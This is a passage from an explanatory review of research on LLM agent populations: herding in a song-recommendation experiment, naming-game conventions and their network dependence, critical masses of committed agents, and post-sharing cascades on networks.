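Unpredictability measures how much parallel worlds differ from one another. For each song, it is the average difference in share over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds:

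uᵢ = (1/28) Σ |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|, summed over all pairs of worlds j and k.

The overall figure U is the average of uᵢ over the 48 songs. For the independent condition, the researchers repeatedly split the 1,440 agents into two random groups of 720 and compare the groups.

For example, the two songs in a catalogue might receive 60% and 40% of recommendations when agents choose alone, 90% and 10% in one influence world, and 20% and 80% in another. Without the small correction to the counts, the divergences for the two influence worlds are about 0.23 and 0.33. Each song's share differs by 70 percentage points between these worlds, so U is 0.70. If both worlds had instead ended at 90% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.23 in each, but U would be zero because the counts would have changed the agents' recommendations in the same way both times.

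To measure self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues follow van de Rijt and split each world's recommendations into two halves. They calculate the rank correlation between the songs' counts in each half and their counts in the independent world. The change is

Δρ = ρ₂ − ρ₁,

where the second half leaves out all recommendations from the first. Suppose agents choosing alone rank four songs A, B, C, D. The first half of an influence world ranks them D, A, B, C, which gives a correlation of −0.2. If the second half ranks them A, D, B, C, the correlation is 0.4 and Δρ is 0.6. The world has moved towards the independent ranking, although D is still two places too high.

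### How far the agents herded

Every model's influence worlds diverged from its independent choices, whether or not the list was sorted. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure with the unsorted list (weak influence) and four times with the sorted list (strong influence). The ratio was lower with the sorted list because sorting raised human divergence more steeply than it raised the agents'. Divergence was greater with the sorted list for 12 of the 13 models, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

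The researchers also compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with eight models that answer directly. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

Results also differed widely between worlds. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 in the independent condition. These values are small because U is averaged over 48 songs, most of which have small shares. Multiplying U by 24 gives the average share of recommendations that would have to go to different songs for two worlds to match. That share was about 7% without any counts and 57% with the sorted counts, rising to about 70% among the non-reasoning models.

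All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

A measure of concentration alone would have missed much of this, because two worlds can be equally unequal but have different hits. The Gini coefficient is zero when all songs have equal shares and approaches one when a single song gets all the recommendations. It rose from 0.446 in the independent condition to 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. Among people choosing alone, it was only 0.187. Agents on the same model already concentrated on the same songs before they saw anyone else's choices.

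The results held when Hashemi and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.7 for the non-reasoning models. Average divergence from independent choices under strong influence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four had a larger effect. It cut average divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability, which measures how much the worlds differ from one another, fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201. The models stayed in nearly the same order.

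### The first 30 agents

If small accidents at the start decide the outcome, early choices should predict later ones better than independent choices do. Hashemi and colleagues correlated song shares among the first 30 agents in each world with shares among all later agents in that world. They also correlated the shares in the influence worlds with those in the independent world. Both correlations can range from −1 to 1:

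| Population | Weak: independent choices | Weak: first 30 | Strong: independent choices | Strong: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The ranking from the first 30 agents was the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. In the sorted worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the other 690 agents reproduced this early ranking almost exactly, though it bore little relation to what the model recommended when it saw no counts.

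Early and late agents on the same model share the same tastes, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents is not by itself evidence of herding. GPT-5 has a correlation of 0.823 under weak influence, but its independent choices predict the outcome even better. Sample size also affects the comparison with people. In the first Music Lab experiment, 30 participants made about 35 downloads, spread over 48 songs, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The early human shares were therefore noisier, which alone would lower their correlation with later choices.

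### Whether the agents corrected themselves

In the human worlds, the rank correlation with independent choices rose between the two halves by an average of 0.140 under weak influence and 0.085 under strong influence. For the AI agents, it rose in some models and worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call cascades that persist like this "runaway", though they accept that the cascades might still correct themselves in longer runs. The calculation with w = 0.9 shows that a population could correct itself far too slowly for the correction to be visible with 720 agents.

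A change near zero can also occur because a population stayed close to its independent ranking from the start and had little to correct. Evaluators should therefore report both correlations as well as the difference between them. Reporting both matters more for a model like GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 4B, whose sorted worlds ended far from its independent choices and had plenty of room to move back.

### Herding and model capability

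More capable models herded less. The researchers measured capability with the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines benchmarks of agentic tasks, coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of statistical significance. Under strong influence, GPT-5, which scored 35, diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, which scored 1, diverged more than eight times as far.

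These models make it hard to tell whether capability or reasoning made the difference, because the reasoning models also had higher capability scores, averaging 32.0 against 11.4 for the others. A few pairs of models with similar scores gave mixed results. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 19, stayed much closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, a non-reasoning model that scored 21. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 24 without reasoning, stayed closer than GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model that scored 19.

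Comparing the same models with and without reasoning gives cleaner evidence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when they replied directly and 6.7% when they first reasoned step by step. This suggests that reasoning plays a role, although the seven answers were fixed in advance, so the model's reply could not influence the other participants.

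In a different kind of group, conformity had no obvious relation to capability. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents into discussions of a workplace rule or social norm that 16 of them had instructions to oppose privately. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of these opponents failed to voice opposition in public. GPT-4o mini conformed least, at 64%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 conformed about 90% of the time. With songs, GPT-4o mini was swayed more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under strong influence, the correlation with independent choices was 0.149 for GPT-4o mini and 0.779 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

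YS told the opponents that they wanted to fit in, while the song agents had no reason to please anyone. Even after YS removed that instruction and the description of a false consensus, conformity stayed between 52% and 92%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that resists a popularity count will also speak up against a group.

The type of choice also matters. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but mostly when the group's answer was close to the model's own, and negligibly when it was far away. In a list of 48 unfamiliar titles, an agent may find many songs about equally appealing, so the counts can strongly affect its choice. Tasks with one clearly better answer could produce less herding.

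The song experiment also leaves out the most capable recent models. The highest-scoring model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an index score of 48, while Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 on the same version of the index in August. Scores from later versions are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 51. The trend suggests that stronger models would herd less on this task, but Hashemi and colleagues expect that harder tasks, communication and incentives to conform could make cascades more likely again.

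### Limits of the human comparison

The "nine times" and "four times" figures come from comparing two different experiments. People listened to songs by real bands and decided whether to download them, whereas agents read the lyrics of generated songs and decided whether to recommend them. People could sample as many songs as they wanted, and they listened to nearly four on average, though the median participant listened to only one. Every agent had to pick four, to match the human average. In the first human experiment the songs appeared in a grid, while agents always saw a list.

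Song position also complicates the comparison. Even when the order was random, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list. Most models chose almost evenly from all positions, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini had a modest preference for the top. When the most popular songs come first, some apparent human herding is probably reluctance to scroll, so the four-fold gap under strong influence may understate how much more the agents responded to popularity. The researchers suggest checking this by listing the least popular songs first. Agents that follow the counts would then pick from the bottom.

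Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark and call for an experiment in which people do exactly the same task as the models. Comparisons among the models are more reliable than comparisons with people, because all 13 models had the same songs, prompts and conditions. The evidence that counts caused the herding is stronger still, because it comes from comparing each model only with itself.

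### Cascades without a network

The agents in this experiment had no contacts and exchanged no messages. They influenced one another only through the counts, which every agent saw in full, so they had global observability by design. The researchers could also observe everything, because their software produced every prompt and recorded every recommendation. An evaluator doesn't need a network model for these agents, or for AI customers of a shop or app store that shows them all the same sales figures.

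Even without a network, showing one agent a fixed set of counts would reveal only how strongly it follows them. The outcome is unpredictable because each recommendation changes the counts the next agent sees, so the evaluator has to add each recommendation to the counts and repeat the whole process several times, with the counts starting at zero each time.

No run limited the counts to an agent's contacts, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would weaken or worsen the cascades, or how large an error an evaluator would make by assuming a shared count where none exists. The two-song example suggests one possible error. Suppose its two worlds are equal halves of one population, and agents see only the counts from their own half. Together, the halves give the songs 55% and 45% of recommendations, close to the independent shares of 60% and 40%. The divergence for the whole population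 is only 0.005, compared with 0.23 and 0.33 in the separate halves. An evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that almost no herding had taken place.

Van de Rijt's experiment hints that restricted visibility can also make herding last. In an extra condition, people saw the overall counts but could choose only from options that two randomly assigned earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the software chose it for them. The less-liked option became permanently dominant in two of the seven pairs, whereas it lost its lead in all seven when people could choose freely. Van de Rijt points out that most participants in the restricted condition never had the chance to choose the better-liked option. This condition limited the options rather than the counts, so it differs from experiments on post sharing in which agents see only how many of their own contacts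 have shared something.

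## Agreement on a convention, with and without a network

In the naming game, agents try to agree on a word. Each agent knows only what happened in its own last few meetings, whereas the agents that recommended songs could all see the same running total. Researchers use the game as a simple model of how conventions form, because any word will do as long as everyone uses the same one. They have run it with language models both in well-mixed populations, where any two agents can meet, and on networks.

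### How the game works

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. For each meeting, software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent stores both choices and the result in its memory, which holds its last five meetings. A round again contains as many meetings as there are agents, so an agent takes part in two per round on average.

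The prompt gave each agent the rules, its memory and its score. It did not mention a population or where partners came from, and agents earned nothing for agreement across the group. Yet when agents could choose from ten letters, groups of every model settled on a single letter. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds.

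### Biased groups of unbiased agents

Although all the letters work equally well, some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a game where agents based on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M.

An agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 tests, which is consistent with having no preference. After one meeting, it chose M 48.7% of the time, averaged over the four possible results of that meeting. After two meetings, it chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely memories.

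The preference appears because the model responds differently to the two letters in its memory. An agent that has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next chooses M 84.8% of the time. If the letters in its memory are swapped, it chooses Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore comes up in more successful meetings, and because agents repeat what has just succeeded, the group agrees on M more often than on Q.

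The bias is a property of the single model. An evaluator would miss it by testing the model with an empty memory, but could find it by testing the model with every memory it might have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for games with two words. Each meeting has four possible results, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each word.

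The resulting table is the model's policy. In a simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word according to the probabilities listed there, so the language model doesn't have to run at every meeting. These simulations closely matched games with live models and made it possible to study populations of many thousands of agents.

### From two agents to ten thousand

Flint and colleagues extracted policies from four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. For eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, they compared the word an agent favoured when its memory was empty with the word groups of 24 agents agreed on.

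Interaction changed agents' preferences in three ways, all of which appeared in both GPT-4o and Llama. With "American" and "Mexican", it amplified agents' existing preference for "Mexican". With "White" and "African", agents had no initial preference, but groups favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents initially favoured "straight", but groups favoured "gay". In a standard naming game where agents have a fixed bias, only amplification occurs. Models that behave similarly when tested alone can also settle on different words in groups. With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

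Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o populations chose "African" over "White" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide the result. In a large group, chance matches in both directions largely cancel out, so even a slight asymmetry in the policy decides the result.

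The population size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word is favored, as Llama populations reversed the initial preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents. An evaluator who tests a small population, such as ten agents, may therefore see two possible outcomes where a full-sized deployment has only one.

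The naming game becomes more predictable with a larger population because agents start at the same time in separate pairs, which gives more independent starts to average over. Adding agents to the song experiment would not have had this effect, because everyone saw the first 30 agents' choices, and those could influence all later choices however many agents followed.

Flint and colleagues explain the behaviour of large populations with a mean-field theory, a set of equations that predicts the outcome from average interactions without simulating each agent. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k. Up to the choice of time unit, this share changes as

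dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k and the sum counts those that arrive at it.

Agreement on either word is a resting point of these equations, because once everyone's memory is full of that word, it stays that way. Agreement is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or both agreements are stable but a population that starts with empty memories moves towards the favoured one. Llama has two exceptions, "less" and "more", where neither agreement is stable, and "old" and "young", where one is unstable and the other borderline. Large well-mixed Llama populations never agreed on a word from either pair.

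Using the product xᵢxⱼ assumes that the memories of two agents that meet are unrelated. This is reasonable when partners are drawn from thousands of agents, but not on a network where the same few agents keep meeting.

### When each agent sees all the others

Even in a well-mixed population, a naming-game agent remembers the choices of at most five partners. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies agents that see the whole group. Each agent holds one of two arbitrary opinions, and half the group starts with each. Software picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of every other agent's current opinion, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and no reward for agreeing. The software also swaps the names of the opinions at random, so a model's preference for a particular letter can't build up.

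The researchers describe the state of the group by m, the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. For nine of the ten models they tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The "majority force" β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of the group supports an opinion, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 77%. When β is below one, no lasting majority forms. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula, and it sometimes went against small majorities.

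For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for complete agreement rose. Larger groups need a higher β because, even when nearly everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number drops to one when β = (ln N)/2, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required β overtook the model's β at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still reach complete agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

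These limits depend on defining coordination strictly, as every agent holding the same opinion. For example, a group of 1,000 with β = 2.5 is well below the required 3.5, yet the formula implies that only about seven agents would disagree with the majority at any time, and that two agents picked at random would agree 98.6% of the time. Flint and colleagues count a population as having reached consensus once 98% of recent meetings are matches, so they would have counted this group.

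De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw lists of choices.

Larger naming-game populations are more predictable, while larger groups of fully informed agents struggle to agree. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the agents' prompts differ. A naming-game prompt has the same form and length in a population of ten as in one of 10,000, so an evaluator can measure the policy once and simulate any size. When agents see everyone, the prompt grows with the group and the agents' response changes too, so the evaluator has to measure the response again at each size. Trouble counting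 probably doesn't explain the change, since the models did about equally well at simple counting tasks with short and long lists.

### The same game on four networks

Passaro and colleagues used the policies of Flint and colleagues to run the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The policies, the eleven word pairs and the five-meeting memory stayed the same, but agents could meet only their contacts. The researchers compared four networks, with these features at 10,000 agents:

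| Network | Average links per agent | Spread of links |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 | Everyone has the same number |
| Hub-heavy | 8.6 | Half have four or five, and hubs have up to 100 |
| Near-equal | 4.8 | 84% have four or five |
| Random regular | 4.0 | Everyone has four |

In the main simulations, software picks a link at random, and the two agents it connects play one game. A fully connected network is therefore equivalent to a well-mixed population.

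The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. Flint and colleagues measured the policies without a network, and Passaro and colleagues assume that adding one does not change them. This assumption is fairly safe in this game because the prompt never mentions a population or identifies partners, so an agent with a given memory would read the same text on any network. A separate test is needed to find out whether responses measured without a network carry over to agents that know who their contacts are.

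GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations generally agreed fastest on the fully connected network, followed by the hub-heavy, near-equal and random regular networks, in that order. QwQ-32B populations of 10,000 took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree on the random regular network as on the fully connected one, depending on the word pair. The slowdown was largest for "she" and "he".

Most of this difference comes from the number of links. When Passaro and colleagues gave every agent in the random regular network 16 links instead of four, no QwQ-32B pair took more than 1.8 times as long as in the fully connected population. With 256 links, none took more than 1.05 times as long. A well-mixed test would therefore give a good estimate of speed for 10,000 agents that each have a few hundred randomly chosen contacts, even though almost all pairs could never meet.

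Llama did not follow the pattern. Its well-mixed populations reached agreement on nine word pairs. For three of these, the network had no clear effect on speed. For another three, agreement was fastest on the sparse networks and slowest on the fully connected one. For two others, agreement was fastest on the fully connected network, and the other networks were indistinguishable in speed.

On the hub-heavy network, hubs learned to coordinate slightly earlier than other agents. Agents with four or five links typically needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach the same success rate. But by the time each group reached that rate, a hub had taken part in about eight times as many meetings as one of these agents. The extra meetings helped a hub only a little, because it can't reliably match its partners until they have begun to agree among themselves.

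### Networks that change the outcome

The network usually did not change which word won. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents reached agreement in every run on every network. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on all four networks, so a well-mixed test would have correctly predicted the usual winner.

The exceptions were two GPT-4o pairs. "She" beat "he" in every run on the fully connected network with 5,000 or more agents, but on the random regular network "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the fully connected network, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the random regular network and between 54% and 88% on the near-equal network. Both reversals became stronger in larger populations, so small population size does not explain them.

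The other two combinations were the Llama pairs on which large well-mixed populations never agreed. With "young" and "old", no run on the fully connected network reached agreement at any of the four sizes, while every run on the near-equal and random regular networks did. On the hub-heavy network, 7% of runs reached agreement with 1,000 agents and none did with more. With "more" and "less", the only runs that reached agreement were 10% of those on the random regular network with 1,000 agents.

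In a smaller population of 200 Llama agents, agreement on "young" or "old" took an average of 2,160 rounds on the fully connected network and 51 on the sparse random regular network. For "more" and "less", the averages were about 188,700 and 87. The sparse network sped up agreement about 42-fold for the first pair and more than 2,000-fold for the second, but it slowed QwQ-32B twelvefold.

### Reshuffling the neighbours

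In a sparse network, unlike a well-mixed population, agents have few links and keep meeting the same partners. To separate the effects of these two differences, Passaro and colleagues reran the game while reshuffling all the links before every meeting, so that each agent kept its number of links but no longer had lasting neighbours.

With reshuffled links, neither Llama pair ever reached agreement on the near-equal or random regular network, at any of the four population sizes. The policies and the number of links per agent had not changed, so the agreement on "young" or "old" must have depended on agents keeping the same neighbours. Llama agents choosing between "African" and "White" still agreed with reshuffled links, so reshuffling does not prevent agreement in general.

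The probable reason is that partners who meet repeatedly can build up a local agreement. On a network with four links per agent, an agent has a one in four chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row, compared with one in 999 in a well-mixed population of 1,000. Two agents that have just matched on a word may soon match on it again, which fills their memories with that word. The mean-field equations leave this out because they treat the partners' memories as unrelated. But keeping the same neighbours is not enough to produce agreement on "young" or "old", since runs on the hub-heavy network also had fixed neighbours and almost always failed to reach it.

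In the control, every agent has four links and the software reshuffles them before each meeting, so any two agents are equally likely to meet, as in the well-mixed game. Every difference between the random regular and fully connected networks, including the twelvefold slowdown and the two reversed GPT-4o pairs, must therefore come from agents keeping the same neighbours.

Local agreement usually hinders agreement across the whole network, because different parts may settle on different words. On the hub-heavy network, reshuffling the links made agreement faster in 31 of the 42 combinations that always reached it and slower in three. The typical reduction in time was 14%, but 45% for the ten slowest combinations.

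### Live models on small networks

All of Passaro and colleagues' networks join agents at random, so they contain few tight clusters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested the arrangement of links more directly, using live agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used eight networks of 16 agents, and every agent had exactly three links. Four networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which the researchers call centralized, had longer paths and either tighter clusters or a more centralized structure. Agents chose from ten letters and played 1,600 games per run, or about 200 per agent.

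The centralized networks consistently kept more competing conventions. Every agent in the experiment had three links, so this effect came from the arrangement of the links, not their number. This suggests that networks made of separate communities may fail to reach agreement more often than the random networks Passaro and colleagues used.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert let agents remember their last two, five or ten meetings. Longer memory made populations on decentralized networks settle more slowly and those on centralized networks settle faster. But the centralized populations were getting stuck with several conventions sooner, not agreeing on one. An evaluator who measured only the time until choices stopped changing could mistake this for an improvement. The result is also a reason for caution about Passaro and colleagues' simulations, in which agents always remembered five meetings.

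The live agents mostly chose the letter that their recent partners had used most often, rather than the one that had earned them the most points. For example, an agent might have played P against P, P against J, and M against J. P has the best average score, but the agent's partners used J most, so such an agent would choose J.

### Committed agents and where they are placed

A population that has agreed on a word can still change it. Researchers test how firmly a convention holds by measuring its critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that overturns it. Committed agents always use a rival word, whatever happens in their meetings.

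Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, in well-mixed groups of 24 or 48 agents. It ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the word. The word that a model's groups tended to settle on, which the researchers call the strong convention, was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak convention even without any committed agents. In experiments with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

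On a network, the position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. Passaro and colleagues placed them in populations of 10,000 in three ways: at the agents with the most links, at random, or at the agents with the fewest. These are the median critical masses over all four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change:

| Network | At hubs | At random | At low-degree agents |
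|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-heavy | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Near-equal | 6% | 13% | 15% |

In the typical case on the hub-heavy network, about 260 committed agents placed at hubs had the same effect as 1,600 placed at random or 3,500 placed at low-degree positions. For every model and word pair, hub placement required no more committed agents than random placement, and random placement required no more than low-degree placement.

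Hubs are effective because they have more links and so take part in proportionally more meetings. The best-connected 3% of agents on the hub-heavy network average about 54 links each, so they hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents also hold about 16% of the link ends, as do the least-connected 35%, which have about four links each. The same calculation for the near-equal network gives about 13% for all three placements. So the committed agents typically needed about the same share of meetings wherever they were placed. Individual word pairs may differ, because the calculation uses medians.

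The rule for choosing pairs therefore also affects how vulnerable the hubs make a population. If the software first picked an agent and then one of its contacts, an average hub would have 3.7 times as many meetings as the average agent, compared with 6.3 times under the random-link rule. It would then probably take more committed agents at the hubs to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues compared how conventions form under the two rules, but they did not compare the rules with committed agents.

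A well-mixed test cannot measure the effect of where committed agents are placed, because every agent has the same links and the same chance of being picked. The test gives a single critical mass, even though an attacker who knew the network might need only a sixth as many committed agents as one who placed them at random.

### Critical mass from one network to another

If committed agents are placed at random, the kind of network can still change how many it takes. Passaro and colleagues found these median critical masses over the word pairs, leaving out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents:

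| Model | Convention to overturn | Fully connected | Hub-heavy | Near-equal | Random regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 15.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 21.1% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 18.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23.0% | 14.1% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
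| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 23.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In five of the eight rows, the random regular network was the easiest to overturn and the fully connected one the hardest, with the others in between. A well-mixed test would therefore overstate how hard these populations are to overturn. For a strong Phi-4 convention, it would suggest that 10,000 agents could typically withstand 2,000 committed ones, but about 1,300 would be enough to overturn the convention on the random regular network.

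The other three rows do not show this ordering. For strong QwQ-32B conventions, results differed between networks but followed no consistent trend. For weak Llama conventions, the network had no significant effect, and in six of nine word pairs, one to 32 agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention. For strong Llama conventions, the order was reversed, so a well-mixed test would make the convention look easier to overturn than it is on a sparse network.

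The word pair often matters more than the network. With "gay" and "straight", QwQ-32B populations switched from one word to the other when 1.3% of agents, placed at random, were committed to the new word. Switching in the opposite direction required 99.2%. Both percentages were the same on the fully connected and random regular networks.

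## Post sharing when agents see only their contacts

A post-sharing prompt may state how many of the accounts an agent follows have shared something, so unlike a naming-game prompt, it can depend on the agent's place in the network. An agent with 100 contacts then reads different text from an agent with ten, and may respond differently. To test how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used the measured responses of single agents to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, then repeated the predictions with simpler measurements that ignore how many contacts an agent has.

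### The experiment

All the agents run on mistral:7b, a small open-weight language model. At the start of each run, some randomly chosen agents (the seeds) have already shared a post. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. It contains the post and a sentence with the number of accounts the agent follows (k) and how many of them support the post (m). The agent must answer YES or NO to resharing the post.

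The software asks an agent whether to share the post only when another of its contacts has shared it. If the agent declines, the software asks again each time one more contact shares. If three contacts share in the same round, the agent gets three chances, one at each new count of contacts who have shared. Sharing is permanent, and a cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. Agents don't remember earlier decisions and never see how many agents in the whole population have shared.

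The four posts are one-sentence political statements. Two say migration must be limited or stopped, one says the police should be defunded, and one says everybody should have the right to own a gun.

Two of the networks are Erdős–Rényi random graphs, a sparse one with an average of two links per agent and a denser one with five. The third is a hub network grown by the Barabási–Albert method, in which each new agent links to three existing ones. It averages almost six links per agent, but the largest hub has 155. The denser random network and the hub network therefore differ mainly in how unequally their links are distributed.

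In the full simulations, most posts spread most easily on the hub network and least easily on the sparse one. Depending on the post, reaching half of the agents required seeding 5.6% to 14.7% of them on the hub network and 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network.

### How the response changes with the number of contacts

The response function f(m, k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post in a single decision when m of those contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it for 147 values of k between 1 and 155, using the same prompt as in the simulations. They queried the model 200 times for every combination of m, k and post, so each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.035.

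These agents don't follow either of the usual threshold rules, in which an agent shares a post once a fixed fraction or a fixed number of its contacts have shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts have shared a post, an agent shares it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 have, the same fraction, the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

The midpoint of the response, where an agent becomes more likely than not to share, shows the same pattern:

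| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Agents with more contacts need more of them to share a post before sharing it themselves, but this number grows far more slowly than it would if agents required a fixed fraction of their contacts to share. For agents with many contacts, the probability of sharing is close to zero when few contacts have shared and close to one when all have, but it dips slightly in places as more contacts share.

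The content of the post matters most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared a post, the agent shares it with a probability of 0.82 if it is the gun post and at most 0.23 if it is any of the others. When one of two contacts has shared, the probability is 1.00 for the gun post and 0.04 for the post about stopping migration.

Evidence is mixed on how the number of contacts affects adoption and sharing among people. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the fraction of contacts needed for adoption did not seem to depend on how many contacts a person had. On Twitter, users with many contacts were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention. Each prompt in this experiment contains only one post, so the agents have no such competition.

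### From one decision to repeated exposure

The response function gives the probability of sharing at a single decision, but an agent may decide several times as more of its contacts share. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared and 0.3 when two have. It declines both times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the probability that it has shared after both decisions is 0.37, not 0.3.

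In general, this effective response is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Even if a hub has only a 1% chance of sharing at each of the first 20 counts, it has an 18% chance of having shared after all 20.

The effective response never falls as m rises, even where the single-decision response dips, because another exposure can only add another chance to share. It depends on how many contacts have shared, not on their order. The process is equivalent to randomly assigning each agent a fixed threshold at the start. In the example, 10% of agents would have a threshold of one contact, 27% would have a threshold of two, and 63% would have a higher threshold or never share, however many contacts did. The experiment therefore produces a threshold model like Granovetter's, but with measured thresholds whose distribution depends on how many contacts an agent has.

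Multiplying the probabilities is correct only because each decision is independent of the earlier ones. If an agent remembered declining and always stuck to that answer, its overall probability of sharing in the example would stay at 0.1, however many more contacts shared the post.

### Predicting the final size

With the effective response, Baumann and Starnini can predict the size of a cascade without simulating agents. They use a mean-field theory that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. It first finds q, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares the post:

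q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ eₖ A(k, q).

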